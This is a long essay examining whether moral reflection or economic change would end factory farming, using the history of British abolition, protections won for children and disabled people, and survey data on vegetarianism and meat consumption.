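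Many abolitionists also expected God to punish England for slavery. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen told readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the source of the divine anger behind the country's wars. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the motives were more parochial and religious than cosmopolitan, and that ending slavery was one part of a program to save England. Anthis and Anthis recount an episode that fits this reading. After a revolt in the colony of Demerara in 1823, colonists killed about 250 enslaved people and sentenced a white missionary to death for the revolt. He died in prison, and the British public was far angrier about him than about the enslaved people who were killed.

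The Dissenters never came close to a majority. Kaufmann and Pape explain the Dissenters' success by a "saintly logroll", in which politicians who don't share a moral cause adopt it because they need the support or good reputation of people who do. In 1807 conservatives gave way on the slave trade partly because ending it was less threatening than demands for the vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about a fifth of voters, elections were usually close from 1835 on, and no government wanted to offend them. Kaufmann and Pape built their theory from this single case and say it can't show how widely the theory applies.

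This finding is a particular problem for Yudkowsky's extrapolation. One of the Dissenters' strongest reasons to pay for ending slavery was their belief that God was about to punish England. If that belief was false, an AI that corrected it would have found people who still opposed slavery but had less reason to pay for ending it. Better information can make people more willing to help animals, but it can also remove a false belief that had led them to help.

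### Disapproving without acting

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that earlier writers tended to assume that people who had come to hold antislavery ideas would naturally act on them. In his experience of everyday life, people seldom do. They hear terrible news, agree that it is terrible, and do nothing about it. During the American Revolution, both sides knew that slavery was shameful, since American patriots blamed British merchants for it and the British blamed American planters. Yet very little changed in the short term.

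Brown thinks the best analogy is eating meat. He says that people can now feed themselves without killing animals and know that the killing is cruel, but carry on because everyone does. They also don't have to watch it, since they get their meat in a shop or on a plate. He would not be surprised if people 30 or 120 years from now thought us moral infants who had failed to notice the cruelty. They would be wrong about that, because we have noticed it.

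Opinion surveys give this some support. Anthis and Anthis cite a 2017 Sentience Institute survey in which 47 percent of US adults supported a ban on slaughterhouses, though only 3 to 5 percent of Americans are vegetarian. They warn that people may answer such questions to look good. Brown also attributes more guilt to meat eaters than many of them would admit to. Plenty of people believe that killing an animal for food is fine if it lived well, so his analogy fits cages and crowding better than it fits eating meat as such.

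According to Brown, people usually acted because of something else they also cared about. The American Revolution turned slavery into a way of scoring political points. Some Quakers first gave up owning slaves to be better Quakers. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important campaigner in England, was in his early twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown can think of only one abolitionist, the American Quaker Anthony Benezet, who had no other purpose that mattered to him as much. Brown does not regard the rest as insincere, and his account is kinder to them than Kaufmann and Pape's, but all three think concern for enslaved people was rarely enough on its own.

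The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposes honor as the missing motive. In his account, Britons wanted their country to deserve respect, and working people came to feel that slavery degraded all manual labor, including their own. Davis, reviewing Appiah in The New York Review of Books, thinks this partly explains what Williams's critics left unexplained, but that Appiah underrates religion and moral argument. He also notes that the politicians who freed the slaves seemed indifferent to the starving Irish and to children in British mills, so a general growth of compassion can't be the whole explanation either.

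This weakens the idea that animals would be treated well if people only thought harder. If people disapproved of slavery for decades but did little about it until a political crisis and a religious revival prompted them to act, they could also disapprove of factory farming and do little about it.

### Whether abolition had to happen

Brown believes slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century despite industry and machines. Many people assume instead that it was bound to end as economies modernized, and Karl Marx thought advanced societies would grow out of it. Brown argues that slavery would not have become a political issue in the same way without the American Revolution, because everyone in the British Empire except the enslaved benefited from keeping quiet about it. He also sees little reason to think that, without British power, Portugal, France or the Netherlands would have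 given up the slave trade when they did.

Other accounts describe more chance events. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, points to the revolution in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where enslaved people defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti in 1804. The revolt at first frightened Parliament away from reform, but when war with France resumed, Haiti became in effect Britain's ally. By 1807 British politicians also knew that the US Congress was likely to end slave imports the following year, and they did not want the Americans to get the moral credit. Abolition could also be undone, as it was in France, which abolished slavery during its revolution and restored it in 1802.

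In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses Brown's work to argue that moral progress is contingent and could easily have gone another way. If the modern world might have kept slavery, then advanced societies don't inevitably arrive at today's values. MacAskill concludes that people should try to improve those values before any lock-in. By the same reasoning, nobody can count on a society to outgrow factory farming simply because it becomes richer or better educated.

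Some countries abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, contrary to Brown's strongest claim. Haiti's people freed themselves, and Chile (in 1823) and Mexico (in 1829) emancipated their slaves before Britain did, though their leaders may have known of the British campaign. Kaufmann and Pape attribute France's final emancipation in 1848 to its own republican revolution. Brown himself thinks that Massachusetts might have acted without the American Revolution. Quakers, evangelicals and Enlightenment philosophers were objecting to slavery at about the same time, which suggests that some antislavery movement was likely. The date of abolition, and Britain's decision to enforce it on others with the world's strongest navy, look much more like luck.

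Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at the age of six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one, and he doesn't believe historians can say how it would have gone. Contingency is therefore a good reason to doubt that abolition was inevitable, but a poor basis for estimating the chance that animals will be protected.

### Where the two cases match

Anthis and Anthis, who wrote their study for opponents of animal farming, listed many similarities and differences. The most basic similarity is that enslaved people, like farmed animals, were legally property. In a case about the slave ship *Zong*, whose crew had thrown captives into the sea, Lord Mansfield said the case was the same as if they had thrown horses overboard.

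British consumers bought sugar without seeing the plantations, much as shoppers now buy meat without seeing the sheds where animals are kept. The West India lobby, which represented planters and merchants, outspent the abolitionists. It argued mainly about jobs, prices and the health of the economy, and rarely claimed that Black people were inferior. When abolitionists published evidence of cruelty, the lobby called it exaggerated or atypical. Farm lobbies now do much the same. Historians disagree about how strong the West India lobby was. Anthis and Anthis cite a history that ranks it as the most powerful lobby of its time, while Kaufmann and Pape count only 12 to 19 members of the House of Commons committed to it by 1833.

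Some abolitionists also took up the cause of animals. William Wilberforce and Thomas Buxton, who led the antislavery campaign in Parliament, helped found the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1824. Benezet gave up meat, and when relatives asked him to share a bird at dinner, he asked whether they would have him eat his neighbors. The Philosopher's *Animals Property and Personhood* notes that nineteenth-century thinking about slavery, children and the vote also led people to consider the moral status of animals.

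But the Society mostly opposed exceptional cruelty, such as the beating of cattle, and directed much of its criticism at the poor. It pushed out its secretary, Lewis Gompertz, who thought that people should not kill animals. Its founders had already widened their moral circle once, against powerful interests, and they cared about animals. Yet most of them opposed only cruelty that served no economic purpose. Someone who explains moral progress by economic convenience would predict this, and it is some of the most relevant evidence in the history of abolition.

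### Where they differ

Enslaved people fought back. In Jamaica, a revolt that began just after Christmas in 1831 burned more than two hundred plantations. The following year, the British naval commander in the West Indies and a senior official at the Colonial Office warned that there would be more revolts unless emancipation came soon, and the official doubted that the army could suppress a general one. Anthis and Anthis doubt that failed revolts did much to help the cause politically, but this is hard to reconcile with the warnings they report. The risk of further revolts gave Parliament a reason to fear keeping slavery. Farmed animals occasionally injure a worker or escape from a truck, but they don't threaten a government's control.

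Animals also can't give evidence. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, described slavery firsthand in a 1789 autobiography. Anthis and Anthis point out that the British public mostly heard about slavery from white witnesses, so the cause could succeed while relying heavily on allies. Still, any enslaved person could in principle learn English and contradict a planter. A hen can show distress, and people can film it, but she can't contradict a farmer who says she is comfortable.

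Freed people could become paid workers and citizens. Even while slavery lasted, some Black people in the empire were free, owned property and could testify in court, so Britons could already see how an emancipated person might live. Pigs have no comparable role to take up, and a society that stopped farming them would mostly stop breeding them, leaving a few in sanctuaries. Abolitionists could offer planters the same workers on different terms, but animal advocates can't offer farmers anything equivalent.

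Perhaps the most important difference is that consumers could still have sugar after abolition, because free workers could grow it, whereas a ban on animal farming would take away meat, eggs and milk, at least until somebody could make them without animals. Consumers as well as farmers would then need compensation. In 1833 Parliament could pay off a limited number of slave owners, and a government today could probably afford to buy out its livestock farmers on similar terms, but it would not know how to compensate people for the loss of their favorite foods.

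In *Banning markets for moral reasons*, Mann (2022) asks why every country has banned slavery and none has banned animal production. He accepts many of the philosophical parallels but finds that the political economy differs strongly, especially in how the benefits are distributed. He expects the food industry to be decisive in what happens to animals, and considers job losses a clear problem for a ban, whereas the effects of abolition on labor were more complicated. Planters and merchants took much of the profit from slavery, and sugar was still something of a luxury. Most people in rich countries now eat animal products several times a day, so nearly every voter has a small stake in keeping them cheap. The costs of abolition also fell mainly overseas, which made it easier for British conservatives to accept, whereas a ban on animal production would affect farms in the voters' own countries.

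People can still oppose a practice they take part in. Workers in Manchester spun cotton that slaves had picked, and their employers sold cloth to slave ships, yet perhaps two-fifths of the town's adults signed a petition against the slave trade. The boycott of West Indian sugar attracted only about 4 to 6 percent of the population at its height. Far more people were willing to ask Parliament to change the rules for everyone than to change their own shopping. Ballot results can show whether modern voters do the same for animals when they have to give something up.

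The philosopher Nigel Pleasants gives another reason why the difference in products matters. He argues that people stayed complicit in slavery because practical barriers made it hard to imagine doing without it, not because they didn't know it was wrong. If so, reform has to wait until people accept that there is another way to live. Britons had such an alternative in front of them, because they worked for wages themselves, but it was more expensive. The economic historian Robert Fogel, whom Anthis and Anthis cite, calculated that consumers paid 48 percent more for sugar in the first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery.

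The British case therefore suggests that people need an alternative they can picture, though it can cost more than the old practice. If so, cultivated meat might weaken support for factory farms well before it becomes the cheaper option. But vegetarians have shown for centuries that people can live without meat, and most of their neighbors still eat it. People may not accept a substitute as an alternative unless it gives them almost exactly the same meal.

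Anthis and Anthis also list ways in which animal farming should be easier to end than slavery. Advocates can show video from inside farms and slaughterhouses, whereas abolitionists had only drawings and testimony. Dietitians agree that people can be healthy without animal products, and there are environmental reasons to eat fewer of them. Women, who tend to be more sympathetic to animals than men, can now vote. Most of these advantages help a campaign reach people and answer their excuses, but they give people less reason to think, as the Dissenters did, that their own lives and country would be ruined if the practice continued. Climate change and the risk of disease from crowded farms come closest to providing such a reason, but a farm can reduce its contribution to either without treating its animals well.

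### Whether the comparison demeans Black people

Many people object to the comparison itself, however accurate its details. For centuries, slave owners justified slavery by likening Black people to animals. One eighteenth-century writer claimed they were as inferior to white men as apes or oxen were. Someone who puts a photograph of an enslaved man next to one of a cow may intend to raise the cow's status, but most viewers think animals are far below humans, so they see an insult to the man. The animal rights group PETA has drawn anger for exhibits of this kind. Campaigners can also seem interested in the suffering of enslaved people, whose descendants still face racism, only as a tool for their cause.

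Anthis and Anthis agree that crude comparisons can degrade Black people and reinforce racism, especially when white advocates make them, and that they may also backfire on animals. They therefore claim only that both groups consist of sentient individuals whom the law treated as property, and they study how the antislavery movement succeeded so that they can advise the animal movement. They ask advocates not to reduce either group's experience to what it has in common with the other's. A more radical reply would be that the comparison is insulting only because people despise animals, and that people should stop despising them. That is consistent with Singer's argument, but people who have suffered from the comparison would have to wait for everyone else to change their minds about animals.

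The limited answer does little to excuse a poster that equates two kinds of victim, but it is a good defense of Brown's analogy. That analogy is between the people who bought the sugar and the people who buy the meat, so it does not depend on any resemblance between an enslaved person and a farm animal.

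## Moral gains for other groups that had no political power

Enslaved people revolted, escaped and testified against their owners. Animals can't do anything comparable, so if moral progress depends on that kind of resistance, their treatment is unlikely to improve much in a future where humans hold nearly all the power.

In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that powerful people reason badly about arrangements that benefit them. American slaveholders wrote at length that their slaves lived better than wage workers in the North, and many of them believed it. Anderson thinks people's conduct refuted this better than argument did, because slaves kept escaping north and no stream of free workers went south to become slaves. She says that "contention", her word for complaint and disruption that stop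 the powerful from carrying on as usual, "has to come from below".

Anderson's example of a well-meaning outsider is the French philosopher Condorcet. He wanted equal rights for women immediately. He agreed that slavery violated slaves' rights, but his plan for ending it would have kept most of them in bondage for decades. Anderson attributes the difference to bias. Condorcet also lived among white women and not among slaves, which may have mattered too.

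In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about animals. People slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot organize or strike. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this as a reason not to count on past progress continuing, which is a weaker claim than Anderson's. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a response to Anderson, also makes a mild version of the claim. It argues that people win moral progress by taking part in movements, which allows for people who take part on someone else's behalf.

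Anderson's main evidence comes from slavery and the American civil rights movement, in which the victims could resist. Testing whether such resistance is necessary requires looking at groups that were unable to resist. Several of these groups have gained protection, so resistance by the victims can't be strictly necessary, but the reasons they gained it may not apply to animals. Whether they do depends on who acted for the group, what the people in power had to give up, whether the old practice was still profitable, and whether the protectors could see themselves or their relatives in the group.

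### Children

Children have occasionally gone on strike, but adults were mainly responsible for getting them out of factories. Britain's Parliament barred children under nine from most textile mills in 1833, the same year it passed the Slavery Abolition Act. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down two federal laws against child labor before Congress passed a lasting one in 1938. Reformers pressed for such laws out of concern for children, and trade unions did so partly because children worked for less than their members. The laws deprived mill owners of cheap labor and poor families of a wage. By 1938, though, more children were in school and millions of adults were looking for work, so employers needed children less. Congress left broad exemptions for farms, where families and growers still relied on children's labor. Both the timing and the exemptions are what we would expect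 if economic convenience explained moral progress.

Cruelty at home is a better test, because nobody made much money from it. In late 1873, a landlord in New York told Etta Wheeler, a Methodist caseworker, about Mary Ellen Wilson, a girl whose foster mother, Mary Connolly, beat her almost daily and locked her up. According to American Heritage's *The First Chapter of Children's Rights* (2025), the police wanted proof of assault, and charities would take the girl only if someone brought her to them legally. The law forbade assaulting a child but gave outsiders no way into the home. Wheeler's niece then suggested going to Henry Bergh, the founder of the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, reasoning that the child was a member of the animal kingdom.

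Bergh agreed, and in April 1874 his lawyer, Elbridge Gerry, got a warrant to remove the girl. Gerry used an obscure section of the Habeas Corpus Act that covered people in illegal custody. The popular story that he applied the laws against cruelty to animals is false, and Bergh testified that the case had nothing to do with his work for animals. According to JSTOR Daily's *Origins of Child Protection*, people had been asking Bergh to help abused children since 1866, but he had resisted, saying that they were outside his sphere.

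Mary Ellen told the court about the whippings herself, and Connolly went to prison for a year. Bergh and Gerry then helped found the first American society for the protection of children, eight years after Bergh had founded one for animals. That order fits poorly with the idea that moral concern spreads from the family to humanity and only then to other species.

The case was also easier than it looks. Gerry could argue that Connolly was neither the girl's natural parent nor her lawful guardian, so the judge did not have to overrule a parent. Wealthy New Yorkers gave up little by supporting the new society, which Cornelius Vanderbilt helped fund, because its inspectors mostly threatened the privacy of the poor. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Mary Ellen McCormack and the Early Case that Shined Light on Child* quotes a newspaper's warning that Bergh would "break into the garrets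 of the poor" and take children whose parents had only spanked them. The society investigated more than 300 cases in its first year, and later campaigned for child labor laws and a children's court. But in 1989 the Supreme Court held that Wisconsin officials had not violated the constitutional rights of a boy, Joshua DeShaney, by failing to stop his father from beating him until he had permanent brain damage.

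Laws against spanking came much later. Sweden banned all corporal punishment of children in 1979, and The Week's *The countries where smacking children is illegal* quotes a radio correspondent who remembered foreign headlines saying that the Swedes had gone mad. End Corporal Punishment of Children now counts 70 countries with full bans, including Thailand, Switzerland and the Czech Republic, which joined in 2025. Another 25 have promised to follow. These bans passed even though children could not vote and many of the parents who could vote valued the power they were giving up. It helped that every legislator had once been a child and that no industry depended on spanking.

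Although many countries have bans, the same campaigners estimate that only 15 percent of the world's children have full legal protection, since populous countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States have no full ban. The Christian Institute's *NI successfully avoids proposed smacking ban* celebrated the survival of the legal defense of "reasonable punishment" in Northern Ireland. Many parents also ignore existing bans. WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026) estimates that 1.2 billion children a year experience corporal punishment at home, and warns that bans don't always reduce it quickly. Reported rates sometimes rise after a ban, often because people become more aware of the problem and more willing to report it.

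### People with severe cognitive disabilities

Most children grow up and can then speak about what adults did to them, but some people with severe cognitive disabilities never can. In this respect, they are the closest human parallel to animals. Singer's argument for animals also relies on their case.

In *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, Anderson (2005) explains why people might protect people with cognitive disabilities without extending the same protection to animals. Suppose a disabled woman and a parrot could each learn only as much language as a toddler. Anderson thinks that plainly only the woman has a right to language lessons, because a person needs human language to live among other people, while parrots live perfectly well without it. Singer can accept this because he compares interests rather than abilities, and the woman has a greater interest in learning to talk.

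Anderson's other example is harder for Singer to accommodate. If you visited a relative with advanced Alzheimer's disease and found her naked, eating from a bowl on the floor, you would probably protest that the nurses were treating her like an animal, even if she was healthy and no longer understood enough to feel humiliated. Dressing a dog and feeding it with a spoon, however, would only make fun of it. Anderson concludes that people grant each other a dignity that comes from belonging to human society, whatever abilities they have left.

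This seems right about what moves people, and it is bad news for farm animals, because the idea that protects the patient also ranks her above them. Singer would say Anderson has described a prejudice without justifying it. But a prejudice that people still endorse after careful thought would be part of their idealized values.

Families have been the main advocates for disabled people. In 1972, after a television reporter filmed neglected residents at the Willowbrook State School, a crowded institution on Staten Island, parents sued the state of New York. In 1975, the state agreed to move most residents into smaller homes, and Congress passed a law requiring public schools to educate disabled children. Taxpayers have paid for such services ever since, including for people too severely disabled to ever repay the expense through work. This is evidence against the view that people protect others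 only when it costs them little. It isn't evidence of pure altruism, because any voter might have a disabled child or develop dementia.

Kinship also protects people less reliably than these successes suggest. Willowbrook's residents had relatives too, and researchers there deliberately infected children with hepatitis in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1927 the Supreme Court allowed states to sterilize people whom officials judged "feebleminded". The Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest written laws, ordered a father to kill a badly deformed newborn son immediately. Roman fathers were as closely related to their sons as modern fathers are, so something besides kinship must have changed. Disabled children are still at substantially greater risk of corporal punishment than other children, according to WHO.

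Arkansas law now protects some disabled children from being hit at school, but not other children. An NPR analysis published by Michigan Public (2026) found that 15 states still let schools hit children, and that Arkansas's rates were second only to Mississippi's. *Corporal Punishment in K-12 Public Schools* (Bellaire and Dickason, 2024) notes that in 2019 Arkansas forbade its schools to hit children who are intellectually disabled, autistic, or unable to walk or talk. Schools may still hit other children, including those who can easily object. If protection depended on speaking up for oneself, we would expect the reverse. One likely reason for the exception is that schools give up little by making it, since it is hard to claim that a paddling teaches a lesson to someone who can't understand what it is for.

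### Future generations

People who do not yet exist have even less leverage than a child who cannot talk. Living people can pollute future people's air or spend their money without fear of retaliation. People's concern for their own grandchildren helps, but it fades within a few generations. Many laws that protect the future also benefit living voters, so we can learn little from clean air laws, for instance, about how much people would sacrifice for someone in 2300.

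Economists usually discount future harms, reducing their value by a fixed percentage for each year until they occur. At 5 percent a year, a billion dollars of damage 200 years from now is worth about $58,000 today, so a government that followed this calculation would refuse to spend $60,000 to prevent it. Some reasons to discount don't depend on indifference to future people, such as the expectation that they will be richer than us, but these reasons hardly justify ignoring a catastrophe that would make them poor.

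Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, so the pseudonymous essayist Gwern's claim in *The Narrowing Circle* that the future has no explicit advocates is no longer true. The commissioner can review what public bodies do and publish recommendations but cannot overrule those bodies, so future people still depend on living people to act on the advice.

### The movement against abortion

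Opponents of abortion also describe themselves as advocates for beings who cannot speak. They believe a fetus is a human being with a right to life. Supporters of abortion rights generally deny that a fetus has the moral status of a child, at least early in pregnancy, or argue that no being has a right to use a woman's body without her consent. Whether the anti-abortion movement's victories count as moral progress depends on which side is right, but they are evidence about proxies either way.

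Churches and volunteers in the United States campaigned against abortion for nearly half a century after the Supreme Court recognized a right to it in 1973. In 2022 the court withdrew that right, and many states banned or restricted abortion, even though about six in ten Americans told pollsters at the time that it should be legal in all or most cases. Like the Dissenters who opposed slavery, the anti-abortion movement was a committed minority whose votes politicians needed. Its members had also once been fetuses themselves, so they could identify with a fetus in a way that nobody can identify with a hen.

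The anti-abortion movement's demands mainly burdened women who did not want to be pregnant, and who could vote and organize. Later in 2022, voters in conservative Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state's constitution. So a movement can change national law without any help from those it speaks for, but it may lose when the people it would burden get to vote.

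### Beings who have lost moral standing

All of this assumes that we know how moral concern has changed over time. Gwern argues that people see an expanding circle of concern mainly because they forget whom they have removed from it, such as gods, ancestors and the dead. Greeks and Romans gave land, art and food to their gods. Families owed their ancestors offerings, and a man without heirs could fear for his own soul. The bishop who founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 provided for ten chaplains, largely so that they would pray for him. The college now has one chaplain and says two prayers a year for him.

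One could reply that people stopped serving the gods because they stopped believing in them. C. S. Lewis made the same point about witches, arguing that nobody deserves praise for no longer executing them if we stopped because we no longer think they exist. Gwern accepts the distinction but notes that believers neglect their gods too. In Iceland, builders may pause to deal with the elves on a site, but then they go ahead with construction.

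Gwern applies a similar argument to mercy. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, which may show only that traitors can no longer do the country much harm. If so, kindness that appears once it requires little sacrifice could disappear if that changes, and a richer future would be safer for animals only while it stayed rich.

The gods and the dead probably can't suffer from neglect, so excluding them is a different kind of loss from excluding prisoners. Gwern quotes a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in detention in 2008, when officials had confirmed only 935 incidents. Prisoners can talk, sue and riot, and they have relatives outside, but having a voice doesn't help them much if they expect nobody to act on what they say. In one survey, at least 69 percent of those who described abuse had never reported it to prison managers.

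Some animals have also lost standing. Many societies once held snakes sacred, and medieval courts tried rats and insects and sometimes acquitted them. Gwern asks what would happen to India's cows if the country abandoned Hinduism. Belief in their holiness protects them whether or not anyone thinks about their suffering, so an AI that corrected religious errors could remove that protection before anything replaced it. Sacred status did not guarantee good treatment, however. Gwern's examples refute the idea that moral concern only grows, but he doesn't try to measure whether the losses outweigh the gains. He ends by asking whether we should describe the circle of moral concern as shifting.

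### Which of these advantages animals have

Animals also have human proxies. New York had a society to protect animals before it had one to protect children, and many more groups now act for animals. But a hen can't describe her life in court, as Mary Ellen did when Gerry brought her there.

People feel kinship with some animals. Anderson observes that we find it hard to be close to any creature we think of as dinner, so we extend the taboo on eating people to our pets. If she is right, living with people can give an animal some of the protection that humans get from belonging to our species, and that protection could spread to more animals. But few people who eat pork have ever lived with a pig. They also have no selfish reason to protect pigs, as they do to protect people with dementia, which they might develop themselves.

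Cost is a greater obstacle to protecting farmed animals than it was for these other groups. Sweden's ban on spanking closed no businesses and didn't raise grocery prices. Child labor is a closer match because employers and families both profited from it, and the law largely exempted farm work while children were still useful there. Animal farming is still profitable, and most voters eat its products. None of the groups that gained protection through proxies had to overcome a practice that so many people enjoyed every day.

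Future beings could have even fewer advantages. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, point out that people may design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. If that servitude were still wrong, advocates for these minds would have no distress to film, and the minds would tell any investigator that they were happy.

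## Long-run records of vegetarianism, veganism and failed forecasts

Anyone who thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food can stop eating them without waiting for a new law. The share of people who do so is a rough measure of how many act on their concern for animals when that means giving up something they enjoy. It is rough because people also give up meat for their health, their religion or the climate.

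### Vegetarians and vegans in three countries

The most consistent record comes from Gallup (2026), a polling company that has asked Americans since 1999 whether they consider themselves vegetarian. Six percent said yes in 1999 and 2001, 5 percent in 2012 and 2018, 4 percent in 2023 and 5 percent in July 2026. Two percent called themselves vegan in both 2012 and 2026. Each figure could be off by almost two points, so the polls might have missed a change from 4 to 6 percent, but they could hardly have missed a doubling. By comparison, the share of Americans polled by Gallup who had smoked a cigarette in the past week fell from 23 percent in 1999 to 11 percent in 2026.

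People don't always use the labels "vegetarian" and "vegan" as pollsters expect. In 2012, most people who told Gallup they were vegan had just said they were not vegetarian. A Harris poll in January 2026 avoided this problem by asking 2,096 adults what they never eat. In *How Many Adult Vegans Are in the U.S.?* (2026), Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman report that 5 percent never ate meat, fish or poultry, including 3 percent who also never ate eggs or dairy.

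British records go back further but come from several surveys. Regular Gallup surveys paid for by the burger company Realeat (1995) found that 2.1 percent of people were vegetarian in 1984 and 4.5 percent in 1995. Official nutrition surveys then show almost no growth for two decades. Five percent of adults under 65 were vegetarian or vegan in the survey published in 2001, according to Faunalytics' *National Diet And Nutrition Survey (Main Report)*, and the Vegetarian Society's *Facts and Figures* gives 4.5 percent for 2018/19, with children included. Commercial polls give higher figures. *Flexitarian trends*, published by AHDB, which British farmers fund through a levy, reports that 6.1 percent were vegetarian and 1 percent vegan in the year to February 2025, both slightly down on the year before.

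The rise came later in Germany. *Self-Reported Adherence to Vegetarian and Vegan Diets* (Gimpfl, Rohm and colleagues, 2025) found that 6.3 percent of Bavarians were vegetarian or vegan in 2021–23, nearly three times the 2.2 percent in a similar survey two decades earlier. Growth seems to have slowed there too. Clean Energy Wire's *Share of vegetarians in Germany remains stable in 2025* reports that the agriculture ministry's figure, almost one in ten, has barely changed since 2018. *Zielgerichtete Ernährungskommunikation* (2026), a survey by the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), found 7 percent vegetarian and 1 percent vegan.

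Small changes in survey wording can look like changes in what people eat. *What percentage of people adhere to vegetarian and vegan diets in Germany?* (Dittmann, Werner and colleagues, 2023) compiles 38 German measurements from 2005 to 2022, with vegetarian shares ranging from about 1 to 11 percent. In one large panel study, the share was 2.45 percent in 2014, when the question defined vegetarians as people who eat neither meat nor fish. It was 5.42 percent a year later, when the question covered "predominantly or exclusively" vegetarian diets. Dittmann and colleagues still find a rising trend, which also appears in surveys that kept their questions the same.

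### What vegetarians eat, and how long they stay vegetarian

Even a well-worded survey can miscount vegetarians, because some people who call themselves vegetarian eat meat or fish. Dittmann and colleagues cite studies from Finland, the Netherlands and the United States that compared what people called themselves with records of what they had eaten. Between 50 and 80 percent of self-described vegetarians had eaten meat or fish. SBS's *A third of Britons now eat less or no meat* reports a British survey for the supermarket Waitrose in which half of those who called themselves vegetarian or vegan ate meat at weekends, occasionally or on special occasions. A British minister estimated in Parliament that 2 percent of people were vegetarian and that another 3 percent said they were but ate fish (Hansard, 1997).

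These lapses matter less if people eat only a little meat. In Bavaria, interviewers telephoned people on at least two days and asked them to list everything they had eaten the day before. The figures from Gimpfl and colleagues, adjusted to the same number of calories, work out at about 12 grams of meat and sausage a day for vegetarians and vegans and 107 grams for everyone else. The median vegetarian or vegan reported none. So people who call themselves vegetarian or vegan avoid meat less strictly than the label implies, but at least in Bavaria they eat about 89 percent less of it than everyone else.

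Many vegetarians go back to eating meat. Faunalytics' *MORI Survey On Vegetarian Population* describes a 1989 poll in which 3 percent of Britons were vegetarian and another 2 percent used to be. In a survey of about 11,000 American adults, which Faunalytics published in 2014, 2 percent were vegetarian or vegan and 10 percent used to be, so about five in six of those who had ever tried had stopped. A third of those who stopped had lasted three months or less, and just over half less than a year. Counting brief experiments makes the lapse rate higher than it would be among committed vegetarians, though some current vegetarians will eventually stop too.

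A steady 5 percent can therefore hide a lot of turnover. In *How many people intend to go vegan for January 2026?* (2025), Smith reports that 3 percent of Britons planned to try a vegan diet that month and another 3 percent were already vegan. If everyone who planned to try it had done so and kept going, Britain would have had twice as many vegans by February.

### India

India has by far the most vegetarians of any country, and most of them inherited the diet. In a 2006 survey for *The Hindu* newspaper, 31 percent of Indians were vegetarian, including 55 percent of Brahmins, 8 percent of Christians and 3 percent of Muslims. The Pew Research Center later interviewed about 30,000 Indian adults, and 39 percent called themselves vegetarian, including 92 percent of Jains.

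India's National Family Health Survey asks how often people eat certain foods. In 2019–21, about 29 percent of women and 17 percent of men aged 15 to 49 said they never ate fish, chicken or meat, compared with 22 percent of men four years earlier. An Ipsos poll in 2018 found that about one Indian in five was vegetarian, according to Our World in Data's *What share of people say they are vegetarian, vegan, or flexitarian?* (2022). As in Europe, more people call themselves vegetarian than say they never eat meat.

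Religion and caste have kept far more people from eating meat than any modern campaign has. Their influence shows that a large society can live with little meat for centuries, which counts against the view that the appetite for meat is irresistible. But it is weak evidence that moral reflection would have the same effect, because people raised without meat, such as children in Jain families, never have to be persuaded to give it up. This kind of vegetarianism also protects only some animals, since most Indian vegetarians consume dairy products and India produces more milk than any other country.

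### Meat eaten per person

The FAO estimates that the world's meat supply, measured by carcass weight and excluding fish, was about 23 kilograms per person in 1961, 38 in 2000 and roughly 45 in the early 2020s. The OECD and FAO expect meat consumption per person to keep rising until at least 2034.

The American supply of red meat and poultry, by retail weight, was about 98 kilograms per person in 2000. It fell to about 92 in 2014, when beef was scarce and expensive, and has been above 100 for most of this decade. The share of Americans who are vegetarian barely changed during these swings. If 5 percent of people eat no meat, the country eats about 5 percent less meat than it otherwise would, but that reduction grows only if the share of vegetarians does.

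Meat eating has fallen in a few rich countries, and vegetarians were not the main cause. Germans ate 51.6 kilograms of meat each in the year covered by yumda's *Almost 40% of Germans opt for meat alternatives*, the lowest figure since records began and 15 percent less than in 2018. The share of vegetarians hardly changed over those years, but everybody else ate meat less often. The share of Germans who ate meat or sausage daily fell from 34 percent in 2015 to 23 percent in 2024, according to the agriculture ministry's *Ernährungsreport 2025* (2025).

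The pattern looks similar in Britain, where the Vegetarian Society reports that people ate 17 percent less meat in 2019 than in 2008. By 2018/19, 4.5 percent of people were vegetarian or vegan. Even if there had been none in 2008, they could account for only about a quarter of that drop. The rest must have come from meat eaters eating less meat.

Price explains some of the decline in meat eating. In Austria, Heute's *Weniger Schnitzel! Österreicher kaufen weniger Fleisch* (2026) reports that people bought less meat as its price rose 40 percent. But meat consumption in Germany began to fall in 2016, according to Der kritische Agrarbericht (2026), a yearbook critical of industrial farming, and food prices didn't jump until 2022. Gimpfl and colleagues attribute the decline in Bavaria more to health concerns than to environmental ones. The decline may be ending, since German meat production rose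 1.4 percent in 2024.

Concern for animals seems to motivate people who quit meat more than those who cut down. According to Clean Energy Wire, 86 percent of Germans who eat no meat give animal welfare as a reason. Someone who eats less meat for heart health may well replace red meat with chicken, which kills more animals because one pig yields as much meat as dozens of chickens. Britons did something similar between 2008 and 2019, when they cut red and processed meat by about 21 grams a day and added about 3 grams of white meat. Over a year, that is roughly a tenth of a pig less and one chicken more per person. They may therefore have eaten 17 percent less meat but a larger number of animals.

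### Dated forecasts and what happened

In *Walden* (1854), Henry David Thoreau wrote that he had no doubt humanity would stop eating animals as it gradually improved. He gave no date, and early vegetarian reformers rarely did, so nobody can say their forecasts have failed. But more than 170 years later, the world eats more meat per person than at any time since records began.

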